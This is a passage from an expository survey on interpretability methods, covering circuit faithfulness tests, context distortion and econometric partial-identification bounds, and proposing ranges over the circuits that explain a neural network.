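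Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim being tested. If later layers respond only to the sign of an activation, making it unusually large won't change the output. But an unnatural state can also activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a network in which three hidden units add to a score, and a positive score means class A. Inputs from class A activate the first or the second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. They added the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B. Both changed to class A, which a researcher who saw only the outputs would count as a success, but one did so entirely through the third unit, which no natural input activates.

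Their suggested check is to move each patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. The effect then disappears, which they take as confirmation that it was artificial. But the effect also disappears for the other input, which had reached class A through the first unit, as some natural inputs do. In both cases the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural examples of class A. The network doesn't assign that midpoint to class A, so a mixture of normal states need not be a normal state.

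Grant and colleagues also trained alignment maps to keep patched states close to natural ones with the intended variable values. On an artificial task, this training reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and interchange intervention accuracy was above 99% with or without it. Maps that kept the distributions closer also tended to work better on new classes. The researchers caution that keeping patched states close to natural ones lowers the risk of activating a silent pathway but doesn't remove it. An effect may also appear only in contexts that nobody has tested.

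Some researchers now measure how far their patches move the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence (2026)* reports that patching one token position in the language model Gemma 3 recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position recovered none. Both patches moved the activations by similarly small amounts, so general disruption doesn't explain the difference. These small movements are weaker evidence against a specific dormant pathway, because cosine similarity could easily miss a change in a small but important direction. About 95% of pairs of natural activations already had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997.

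Another approach is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models (2026)* proposes counting only interventions that the model's training has prepared it for, with edits to concepts kept within observed values. Keeping edits within observed values would not be enough alone, since the rice network's activations of 1 and 2 are both within their observed ranges. Training on altered states makes those states more normal for the model, but doesn't help explain a model trained without them.

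### Ranking circuits in an altered network

Tests of circuits usually alter much more of the network. In the version that *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)* describes, every connection outside the circuit carries activations from a corrupted run. The circuit's components still compute as usual, but some of their inputs have changed. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this *context distortion*. (The interaction term in activation patching reflects the same kind of dependence for a single component.)

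Geng and colleagues asked whether a standard faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits of the same size. For a circuit S, the score is

F(S) = −average of D(p_M ‖ p_S)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities p_S are from the full network's, p_M. The score is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise. They calculated it on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured Q, the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full network. (For the greater-than task, Q is the share of answers that are valid.) A pair is *misranked* if the circuit with the higher F has the lower Q.

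They first made candidate circuits by swapping parts of a known circuit for other parts of the network, so the results could not be due to a search method. To compute F, they ablated everything outside each circuit by replacing its activations with those from other prompts (*resampling*), with averages or with zeros. They always used resampling to compute Q. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for four published circuits, with the average loss in Q among those pairs in brackets.

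| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1% (2.8 points) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the greater-than task, switching from resampling to zeros raises the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. If Q is the right standard, picking the circuit with the higher score under zeros would be slightly worse than choosing at random. Zeros are not the worst choice for every task, but these results are a reason to be cautious about findings that rely on zeros, including the low-overlap circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

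Misranking was more common among circuits from automatic searches. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits that the same method had found for the same task, using resampling for both scores. The share of misranked pairs was 13.2% for Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep, and 20.6% for ACDC. It was 15.9% for EAP, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, and 24.4% for its variant EAP-IG.

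The average loss in these misranked pairs was less than two percentage points for every method. With 100 test prompts, one point is one prompt, so some of the reversals may be estimation errors. The two scores also measure different things, since a small change in probability can change an answer and a large one can leave it the same. But among the edited circuits for the four published tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs under resampling had a substantial loss of at least five points.

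### Restoring the normal signals

Geng and colleagues tested whether context distortion causes misranking. From the automatic searches, they selected 100 pairs that F misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact network. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

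The search reversed the incorrect ranking for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough, typically the inputs to a single component. The context clearly affects which circuit gets the higher score. But if a ranking is fragile, one of 50 random changes may well reverse it. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would be a useful control. If it reversed those just as often, the experiment would show that the rankings are sensitive to context, but not that restoring normal signals tends to correct them.

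A more basic limit is that Q also comes from an altered network. The jump to 53.4% shows that a ranking based on zeros disagrees with one based on resampling, but not which ranking is closer to the network's normal mechanism. When F also uses resampling, both scores come from the same kind of distorted context, so distortion alone can't explain why they disagree. Even in the restoration experiment, the "better" circuit is the one that did better under resampling.

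Geng and colleagues give some evidence that Q is a sensible standard. In ten artificial networks with known mechanisms, the correct circuits score between 97% and 100%, and Q generally falls as the researchers replace more of a circuit. But the published circuit for Python documentation scores only 34%, and circuits from some of the searches score higher. Either that circuit leaves out much of the mechanism, or it depends on signals that resampling disrupts. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could match the network's answers without using its mechanism.

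Researchers have to alter the network to rank candidate circuits, because an intact network gives the same output whichever circuit they are testing. They therefore can't avoid the distortion, but they can at least repeat the comparison, replacing activations with resampled values, averages and zeros in turn, and report whether the same circuit ranks first each time.

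## How are bounds derived when the evidence leaves several answers open?

When several explanations fit the same evidence, a researcher can still bound the quantity being estimated by finding the smallest and largest values it takes across all of those explanations. Econometricians developed this method for data about people, where it is easiest to follow. The next section applies it to neural networks.

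### Filling in the missing outcomes

Suppose half the patients with an illness took a drug. We score recovery as 1 and non-recovery as 0. The average score was 0.6 among patients who took the drug and 0.4 among those who did not. The estimand is the drug's average effect, meaning the average score if everyone took it minus the average score if nobody did. The observed difference of 0.2 may not equal this effect, because the patients who took the drug may have been healthier or sicker to begin with.

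Let y(1) be a patient's outcome with the drug and y(0) the same patient's outcome without it. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski showed what such records establish if we assume nothing about how patients came to take the drug. The derivation, which Manski (2026) repeats in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits each average into a part that we observe and a part that we do not:

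E[y(1)] = 0.5 × (average y(1) of patients who took the drug) + 0.5 × (average y(1) of patients who did not)

The records give 0.6 for the patients who took the drug. They give nothing for the others, but an average of zeros and ones has to lie between 0 and 1. E[y(1)] is therefore at least 0.3 and at most 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. By the same argument, E[y(0)] is between 0.2 and 0.7. Subtracting the highest value of one from the lowest value of the other, and vice versa, gives

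−0.4 ≤ E[y(1)] − E[y(0)] ≤ 0.6

The width of this range is 1 whatever the records contain. The range for E[y(1)] is as wide as the share of patients who did not take the drug, and the range for E[y(0)] is as wide as the share who did, so the two widths add up to 1. Without records, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the records halve the range.

These bounds cannot determine the sign of the effect, though. Molinari (2020) notes in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a survey of the field, that they always include zero, because any set of records is compatible with each patient having the same outcome either way.

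Now assume that the drug never harms anyone, so that y(1) is at least as high as y(0) for every patient. The average effect then can't be negative, and the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.6. The upper end stays at 0.6 because a harmless drug could have that effect. It would if none of the patients who took the drug would have recovered without it, and all of those who didn't take it would have recovered with it.

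### When bounds are sharp

Bounds are sharp if the same evidence and assumptions do not support narrower ones. We can show this by describing, for each end of the range, a case that fits the records and produces that value. The effect would be −0.4, for example, if none of the patients who went without the drug would have recovered with it, and all the patients who took it would have recovered without it. This would be a strange effect for a drug, but it is consistent with every record.

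Researchers sometimes use an *outer region*, which contains every value that fits the evidence but may contain others too. Molinari notes that outer regions are often easier to derive and may be enough, for instance, to show that a policy does no harm. Her survey also shows how easily an outer region can be mistaken for a sharp one, which contains exactly the values that fit. Suppose that two thirds of a population answer a survey question, and that their answers are spread evenly between 0 and 3. The share of the whole population at or below 1 could then be anywhere from 2/9 to 5/9, and the share at or below 2 anywhere from 4/9 to 7/9. Each range is sharp on its own, but the shares can't be 5/9 and 6/9 together, because that would leave only 1/9 of the population between 1 and 2, and the people who answered already put 2/9 there.

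### What each assumption adds

Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds but make the result less credible. Manski calls this the *law of decreasing credibility*, though he admits that credibility is hard even to define, and the law gives no way to measure it. In keeping with this law, Molinari recommends starting with the data alone, then adding assumptions and reporting how each one changes the range.

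In *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, Bellot (2026) uses a small job-training example to bound what the employment rate would be if everyone were trained. Half the people received training. Of these, 70% had jobs, compared with 40% of the rest.

| Assumption | Employment rate if everyone were trained |
|---|---|
| None about who trained or how training works | 35% to 85% |
| Training never costs anyone a job | 55% to 85% |
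| People who trained were at least as employable, on average, as those who did not | 35% to 70% |
| Both of these | 55% to 70% |
| Hidden factors change the odds of training by at most a factor of three | 46.7% to 80% |
| No hidden factors affect both training and employment | 70% |

Most studies would report only the last row. The table lets readers who doubt its assumption stop at an earlier one.

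An assumption can also let us combine evidence from different groups. Manski imagines three doctors whose records put a treatment's survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true rate is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The first range, though the narrowest, doesn't affect this result. The doctor's identity is an *instrumental variable*, like rainfall in the market for a crop. It affects which treatment patients receive but is assumed not to affect how they respond to it.

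### Listing the possible types of patient

We could derive Manski's bounds by simple arithmetic, but problems with more variables or several sources of data need a more systematic method. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl developed one in the 1990s and applied it in 1997 to trials in which some patients do not follow their assigned treatment. They list every way a patient could respond, treat the share of patients who respond each way as an unknown, and find the shares that minimize or maximize the estimand.

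With one drug and two outcomes there are four *response types*.

| Type | Outcome without the drug | Outcome with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 0 | 0 |
| Helped | 0 | 1 |
| Harmed | 1 | 0 |
| Always recovers | 1 | 1 |

Patients of some types may be more likely to take the drug than others, so we need separate shares for those who took it and those who did not. Let n₁, h₁, k₁ and a₁ be the shares of all patients who took the drug and are, in the order of the table, never recovering, helped, harmed and always recovering. Let n₀, h₀, k₀ and a₀ be the matching shares for patients who did not take it. The records from the drug example give four equations:

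h₁ + a₁ = 0.3 (took the drug and recovered)

n₁ + k₁ = 0.2 (took the drug and did not recover)

k₀ + a₀ = 0.2 (went without and recovered)

n₀ + h₀ = 0.3 (went without and did not recover)

None of the shares can be negative. The average effect is the share of patients helped minus the share harmed, h₁ + h₀ − k₁ − k₀.

This is a *linear programme* because the estimand and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve such problems routinely, and this one is easy to solve by hand. The effect is largest, at 0.6, when h₁ and h₀ are both 0.3 and k₁ and k₀ are both 0. It is smallest, at −0.4, when h₁ and h₀ are both 0 and k₁ and k₀ are both 0.2. These are Manski's bounds again, and they are sharp because the programme covers every combination of shares that fits the records.

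Many assumptions are easy to add. For example, assuming that the drug never harms anyone sets k₁ and k₀ to 0. If an assumption contradicts the data, the programme has no solution, and the researcher learns that the assumption is false. In Bellot's job-training example, the data contain four combinations of training and employment. If we count trained and untrained people as separate types, each combination needs at least one type of its own, so the programme has no solution when we allow only three.

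In a trial where some people ignore their assignment, we also have to list how people respond to the assignment. Some would enrol in a programme only if offered a place, some only if not offered one, some always, and some never. Combined with the four ways of responding to the programme, this makes 16 types. In one of Bellot's examples, the success rate if everyone enrolled lies between 0.283 and 0.615, assuming that the offer was random and affects success only through enrolment. Without those assumptions, the range is 0.154 to 0.705.

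### How many people does a treatment help?

Even a perfect experiment can leave a range of possible answers. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that 60% of patients recover with the drug and 40% without it. The average effect is 0.2, but the drug could have produced this result by helping 20% of patients and harming none, or by helping 60% and harming 40%.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, used linear programming to bound the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), which is the probability that a person would have the outcome with the cause and would not have it without the cause. For the drug, this is the share of patients it helps. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls such people "responders". Because chance decided who took the drug in the trial, we need only the overall shares n, h, k and a:

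h + a = 0.6

k + a = 0.4

n + h + k + a = 1

It follows that h = 0.6 − a, k = 0.4 − a and n = a. Since k can't be negative, a is at most 0.4, and h therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If p₁ is the success rate with the cause and p₀ the success rate without it, the general result is

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Everyone the cause helps would succeed with it and fail without it, so the share of people helped can't exceed the success rate with the cause or the failure rate without it. That share also can't be less than the amount by which the cause raises the overall success rate, because only the people it helps contribute to that increase.

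Models A and C from the first section lie at opposite ends of such a range, with a PNS of 0 in A and 0.5 in C.

Tian and Pearl also showed that records of what people choose for themselves can narrow the range further. Suppose that, outside the trial, 45% of patients take the drug and recover, 45% go without it and do not recover, 5% take it and do not recover, and 5% go without it and recover. A patient harmed by the drug recovers only without it, so all such patients are in the two 5% groups, and at most 10% of patients are harmed. The share helped is always 0.2 more than the share harmed, so it is at most 0.3. The records alone allow any PNS from 0 to 0.9 and the trial alone allows 0.2 to 0.6, but together they allow only 0.2 to 0.3.

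If we assume that the drug harms nobody, k is 0 and the PNS is exactly 0.2. Combining the two sources of data can show that this assumption is false. If a drug harms nobody, the recovery rate is highest when everyone takes it. So if 80% of patients recovered when they chose for themselves whether to take the drug, but only 60% recovered when everyone took it, the drug must harm some of them.

Bounds of this kind matter in court, where a claimant may have to show that an exposure more probably than not caused an illness. The relevant quantity is the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that a person who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. Tian and Pearl proved that, if nothing else affects both exposure and illness, this probability is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. If the exposure triples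 the risk, the probability could be anywhere from two thirds to 1, so the court can conclude that it exceeds a half without knowing its exact value.

### Adding sampling error

All these calculations treat the recorded averages as exact. With a limited sample, the ends of the identified set are estimates, and a confidence interval has to allow for error in both ends.

In the drug example, suppose the records cover 1,000 patients chosen at random. The standard error of each estimated bound is about 0.0155. Extending the range by 1.96 standard errors at each end gives an interval from −0.430 to 0.630. Intervals built this way contain the whole identified set in about 95% of samples. With 100,000 patients, the extension at each end falls from 0.030 to 0.003. More data therefore shrinks the interval towards the identified set, which runs from −0.4 to 0.6, rather than towards a single number.

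Guido Imbens and Charles Manski noted in 2004 that a researcher may only want the interval to contain the true effect, not the entire set of candidates, which allows a slightly shorter interval. If the true effect is −0.4, the interval misses it only when the estimated lower bound is too high by more than the extension. An error in the other direction doesn't matter, because the upper end of the interval is a whole unit away. An extension of 1.645 standard errors is therefore enough for 95% coverage, and the interval runs from about −0.425 to 0.625. When the identified set is so narrow that an error in either direction could miss the true value, the extension must increase towards 1.96 standard errors, and Imbens and Manski gave a version of the interval that makes this adjustment.

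Bellot analyzes data on 1,640 people at one job-training site, assuming that training never leaves anyone unemployed who would otherwise have had a job. The estimated identified set for the employment rate if everyone were trained is 0.641 to 0.866. The 95% confidence interval, which also accounts for sampling error, is 0.622 to 0.881. Nearly all of this uncertainty would remain even if the site had recorded a million people.

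### Computing bounds in larger problems

The number of response types grows very quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable has four possible ways to respond to one yes-or-no cause, 16 to two, 256 to three and 65,536 to four. The programme may also stop being linear. If two hidden causes are independent, the probability of a combination of types is a product of unknowns, which is much harder to optimise than a sum.

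Bellot's main result is an exact test for when a single linear programme still gives sharp bounds. The test covers discrete variables in causal diagrams where each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes. Researchers can apply it to the diagram and the question before they compute any bounds. The accompanying software, partialid, also reports whether it can certify that the bounds it returns are sharp.

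*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens Tian and Pearl's bounds when only part of the causal diagram is known. It uses the known part to rule out some combinations of types.

Another approach trains neural networks to find the bounds. Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, represent each function in a causal model by a network and train the model to match the observed data while pushing the estimand up or down. Matching the data exactly is difficult, so they solve several easier versions of the problem and extrapolate to an exact match. On problems with known answers, their bounds were consistently closer to the true ones than those of earlier neural methods. This approach has weaker guarantees than linear programming, because an optimiser that misses the most extreme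 model may return a range that is too narrow. Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis, in *Consistency of Neural Causal Partial Identification*, proved that such methods converge to the right bounds as data accumulate, but only under conditions that include a limit on how sharply the functions can change.

Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, draw causal models at random, simulate data from each, and train a transformer to predict the estimand from the data. This avoids solving a new optimisation problem for each dataset. The transformer outputs a probability distribution, and the values with nonzero probability approximate the identified set. The method works only if the random draws can come arbitrarily close to every possible causal model, since otherwise the transformer may assign no probability to a possible answer. Bellot and Dhir prove that their way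 of drawing models meets this condition for discrete variables. In tests with two binary variables and 100 records, the average range was 0.67 wide and took 8.9 milliseconds to compute, compared with 0.71 and more than a second for an older sampling method. Bellot and Dhir have not yet reported results for larger systems.

Manski's bounds also require the outcome to have known limits. Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, try to remove this requirement. They prove a limit, which depends on the share of people treated, on how much the distribution of outcomes among treated people can differ from the distribution if everyone were treated. If 90% of people took a drug, for instance, the probability of any outcome if everyone took it would be within 10 percentage points of its probability among those who did.

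However, Jung and Kang's claim to bound average effects without limits on the outcome is hard to accept as it stands. Suppose half of a population receives training, and their incomes are normally distributed around 50. The incomes that the other half would have had with training could be normally distributed around any number M. The average income if everyone were trained would then be (50 + M)/2. Jung and Kang's inequality holds for every M, so limiting this average to a finite range requires some further restriction.

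### Acting on a wide range

People have long complained that bounds are too wide to be useful. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested judging surveys with missing answers by the largest error the missing answers could cause. Cochran later played the suggestion down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. A doctor who learns that a drug's effect is between −0.4 and 0.6 may have the same complaint, since the drug could help or harm.

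Manski replies that a wide range accurately reports what the evidence supports, and that people can still make reasonable decisions with it. In the drug example, the average outcome is between 0.3 and 0.8 if everyone takes the drug and between 0.2 and 0.7 if nobody does. Under the *maximin* rule, we choose the option with the better worst case, which is the drug (0.3 versus 0.2). Under the *minimax-regret* rule, we choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the other is smaller. Giving everyone the drug could fall short by at most 0.4 and giving it to nobody by at most 0.6, so we again choose the drug.

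Under minimax regret, if the doctor can treat some patients and not others, the doctor should treat 60% of them. The largest possible loss is then 0.24, whether the drug is as good as it could be (0.4 × 0.6) or as bad as it could be (0.6 × 0.4). The two rules don't always agree, and Manski accepts that following either one makes a choice reasonable but not optimal. An all-or-nothing decision also can't be split this way.

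Manski recommends the same approach when the uncertainty concerns whole models instead of a single number. Several dozen groups run climate models, and the historical record doesn't show which model is best. Scientists usually average the models' forecasts. Manski and two colleagues instead treated each model as possibly correct and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the models.

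Some economists respond to wide bounds by choosing an estimand they can identify. A common choice is the average effect among people whose treatment would change with the instrumental variable, such as those who would enrol in a programme only if offered a place. Manski objects that this gives an exact answer to a question policymakers did not ask. His objection is too harsh if the policy is to make more offers of the same kind, but fair if the policy would enrol everyone.

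### Bounds depend on the models considered

Bounds cover only the accounts that the researcher has allowed. Bellot gives an example in which a treatment affects an outcome only through one intermediate step. If a hidden factor affects the treatment and the intermediate step but not the outcome, the average effect lies between −0.08 and 0.12. If the hidden factor may also affect the outcome, the range is −0.48 to 0.52, five times as wide. Both ranges are sharp and come from the same data.

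Even the "no-assumption" bounds assume that the outcome stays within its limits, that the sample represents the population, and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Manski also concedes that the decision rules cover only the possibilities someone has listed, so they don't protect against an explanation nobody has thought of.

A false assumption can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose one doctor's records put the survival rate of their patients between 0.2 and 0.51, and another's put it between 0.5 and 1. If we assume that both groups have the same rate, it must lie between 0.50 and 0.51. This range is narrow because the two original ranges barely overlap, which may mean that the assumption is wrong. If the first range had ended at 0.49, the two would not have overlapped at all, and the records would have refuted the assumption.

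Defenders of partial identification can reply that single estimates also depend on assumptions, usually stronger ones, and that a table of bounds makes this dependence visible. Statisticians have also made bounds less dependent on the models researchers often use to narrow them, which describe how outcomes vary with characteristics such as age. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) gives a method whose bounds are sharp if the model is accurate and remain valid, though wider, if it is wrong. The method does not protect against false causal claims, such as the assumption that a hidden factor has no effect on the outcome.

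## What do bounded claims about a network look like?

Suppose a language model refuses 80% of a set of harmful requests when one of its attention heads works normally, and 30% when researchers ablate that head. The head's average effect is 50 percentage points. But on what share of the requests does the head determine the outcome, so that the model refuses with it and complies without it? On those requests, the head is both necessary and sufficient for the refusal, with the rest of the network running as usual.

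Tian and Pearl's formula from the previous section puts this share between 50% and 70%. The table gives the two extremes for 100 requests.

| | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only with the head | 50 | 70 |
| Refuses either way | 30 | 10 |
| Complies either way | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses only without the head | 0 | 20 |

Both columns give 80 refusals with the head and 30 without it, so a reader who knows only the averages can't tell which is correct. The researchers can find out by running every request with and without the head and counting each of the four outcomes. Publishing those four counts would remove this range, which comes from reporting only averages.

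Pairing the runs also reduces sampling error. If the two averages came from separate samples of 1,000 requests, a 95% interval would span about 46% to 73%. Running the same 1,000 requests both ways would give a single figure, such as 60%, with a margin of about three points.

Rerunning the network still leaves some ranges. If several circuits pass the same test, a statement about "the" circuit may be true of only some of them.

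### A range over explanations

We can treat these circuits as econometricians treat the models that fit their data. We first fix a class of candidates, such as all subsets of a network's components. We then choose a test and a tolerance ε, and keep every candidate E whose error d(E) on the test is at most ε. If θ(E) is the value of the quantity of interest under explanation E, we report

from min θ(E) to max θ(E), over all E with d(E) ≤ ε

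No published study appears to have done this in full for a circuit in a language model, so the construction is a proposal. But we can carry it out by hand on a toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂.

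We set the tolerance to zero, so a circuit passes only if it outputs x₂ for every input. Of the 64 subsets of the components, 16 pass, in two groups of eight. Circuits in the first group contain v₁, both or neither of v₂ and v₃, and both or neither of v₄ and v₅. Circuits in the second group leave out v₁ and contain exactly one of v₂ and v₃ and exactly one of v₄ and v₅. Including v₆ makes no difference in either group.

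Suppose x₁ is something the network should ignore, such as an applicant's sex, and an auditor asks how many components in the circuit respond to it. The circuit {v₁} has none and {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} has four, so the range is 0 to 4. The identified set is smaller than the range because only even numbers occur. This range is exact because we checked every candidate. Méloux and colleagues listed all the perfect circuits in their XOR networks, so exact ranges could be computed there too.

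### Finding alternatives and ruling them out

Suppose the auditor searches for circuits instead of checking all 64 subsets, and finds four: {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}. Each has two components that respond to x₁. The true range is still 0 to 4, but the auditor might conclude that the answer is two because all four circuits agree.

The circuits that a search finds are examples, so they can only give an *inner bound*, which shows that the range is at least a certain width. To get an *outer bound*, which shows that the range is no wider than some limit, we have to check every candidate or prove something about all of them.

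The 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small therefore give an inner bound. As they added circuits, the set of connections used by at least one circuit kept growing and the set used by all of them kept shrinking, which suggests that further searching would change both again. All acceptable circuits share at most the 11 connections common to these 20.

Deliberately searching for circuits that differ can widen the inner bound. For a particular head, one could run one search that penalises using the head, as Chen and colleagues penalised overlap, and another that rewards it, with the same accuracy standard for both. If both succeed, some circuits that pass the test include the head and others don't. If the first fails, that is some evidence that the head is indispensable, but the search may have missed a circuit that works without it.

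The range also depends on the tolerance. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied simulated fly nervous systems in *ApproxBrain*. In one simulator, a published circuit of 148 neurons is enough to produce walking. With a tolerance of 0.05 on the average loss in the walking score, they found no other circuit of that size that passed. At 0.10, others with 148 or 149 neurons also passed. No circuit they made by removing one or two neurons from the published one was sufficient. But a smaller circuit could exist elsewhere in the simulator, so they describe their sizes as the best found, not the true minimum.

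### Proving an outer bound

Hadad and colleagues come closest to an outer bound for circuits in artificial networks. They bound the size of the smallest circuit that passes. Any passing circuit gives an upper limit on this size, and *blocking sets* give a lower limit. A blocking set is a group of components such that every passing circuit includes at least one of them.

For example, suppose {a, b}, {b, c} and {d, e} are blocking sets. A circuit that passes the test has to contain at least one component from each. No single component belongs to all three, so the circuit needs at least two. If the circuit {b, d} passes, the smallest passing circuit has exactly two components.

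Hadad and colleagues find blocking sets by removing a few components from the full network and checking whether the rest still passes. This works only if the test is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. In the toy network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network changes its output, so the method would treat each of them as a blocking set and conclude that every circuit needs all five, even though v₁ passes alone. GPT-2 small has heads that make the wrong name more likely. Adding one of them can also make a circuit worse, so the usual tests are unlikely to be monotonic.

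Hadad and colleagues proved that a stricter test is monotonic. The test requires the circuit to stay close to the full network for every input in a continuous region, and for every combination of values that the ablated components could take over a region at least as large. They checked this with verification software, which proves bounds on a network's output across a whole region instead of sampling points from it. In experiments on small image classifiers, they looked for blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, the circuit they found matched the lower bound on size, so it was the smallest possible.

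Verification can also change which circuits count as acceptable. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in a network that reads handwritten digits by testing them on sampled inputs, but only 19.2% of these circuits stayed within the tolerance across the whole region around those inputs. The figure was 46.5% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Finding a verified circuit for that network took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one. Current verifiers can't handle large language models. A lower limit on a circuit's size also doesn't bound other claims about it, such as whether it contains a particular attention head.

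### Ranges over prediction models

Statisticians have already used ranges like these for prediction models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, asked how much a model has to rely on a variable in order to predict well. They define a model's reliance on a variable as

MR(f) = (expected loss of f with the variable scrambled) / (expected loss of f)

A model reliance (MR) of 1 means no reliance on the variable, and an MR of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss. The *model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest MR among all models in a chosen class whose expected loss is within ε of a reference model's.

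For example, suppose we predict electricity demand from two thermometers that always agree. Demand, in suitable units, is the temperature reading plus random noise, and the variance of the reading is twice that of the noise. A model can put weight w on the first thermometer and 1 − w on the second. Every w from 0 to 1 gives the same predictions, but the reliance on the first thermometer is 1 + 4w², which ranges from 1 to 5. A researcher who fits only one model might report any number in that range.

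Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they studied a broad class of models that predict its scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This inference assumes that at least one of the well-performing models relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

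Their procedure gives an outer bound on the range, because it encloses the whole class of models in a simpler shape and finds the extremes of that shape. They worked it out for linear models and some flexible extensions, and described the neural network case as an open problem.

Fisher and colleagues' range covers different models that predict the same data, whereas interpretability researchers have one network and several explanations of it. We could adapt the range to this case by treating each acceptable circuit as a model and measuring how much its error grows when we scramble a particular head's output. The resulting range would show how much circuits that do the task depend on the head. To measure how much the full network depends on the head, we can scramble the head's output in the full network.

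### Claims that every explanation supports

A test identifies a claim if the claim has the same truth value under every acceptable explanation, even when the test doesn't identify the explanation itself. In the toy network, each of the 16 circuits contains an odd number of the components v₁, v₄ and v₅. We therefore know that a circuit must contain at least one of these three to pass, but not which.

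Researchers more often look for agreement by keeping only the parts that different circuits share, but this can fail badly. The toy network's 16 circuits have no component in common, and the strict core of the copying circuits from Pythia performed poorly in the largest model.

The shared part can still be informative when the circuits differ only because of arbitrary settings. *Attribution graphs* estimate how learned features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Researchers prune the weak connections from these graphs, and the circuit that remains depends on the thresholds they choose. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each graph with several combinations of thresholds and kept the connections that survived all of them. In two language models with one to two billion parameters, this consensus was about 40 times smaller than the set of connections that survived at least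 once.

Parekh then copied the activations of the consensus features from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for all the features that survived at least once. So the consensus features affect the output. But every version came from the same graph, so the method measures only sensitivity to the thresholds and can't reveal an explanation that the graph leaves out.

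Explanations may also agree about a limited set of interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies how to test whether all the hypotheses that fit a record make the same predictions for every intervention up to a given cost. Suppose an alarm sounds only if five switches are on and the power is connected. All the switches have been off so far, and we don't know whether the power is connected. Turning on up to four switches leaves the alarm silent either way, but turning on all five shows whether there is power. The paper proves that such pairs of hypotheses exist for any number of variables. Even if all acceptable explanations of a network agree about ablating up to three heads, they may disagree about ablating four.

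### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

We may be able to tell that two networks work the same way without knowing how either works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) starts from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every such network, so they generate a sample. They take a network and alter components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then compare three networks: A, an altered version of A, and B. The comparison measures how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If A and B have the same interpretation, B should be closer to A about as often as A's own altered version is. Each round makes one comparison starting from A and one starting from B. If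 a network is closer to its own altered version s times in n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 1 if this happens in half of the 2n comparisons, and 0 if it happens in all or none.

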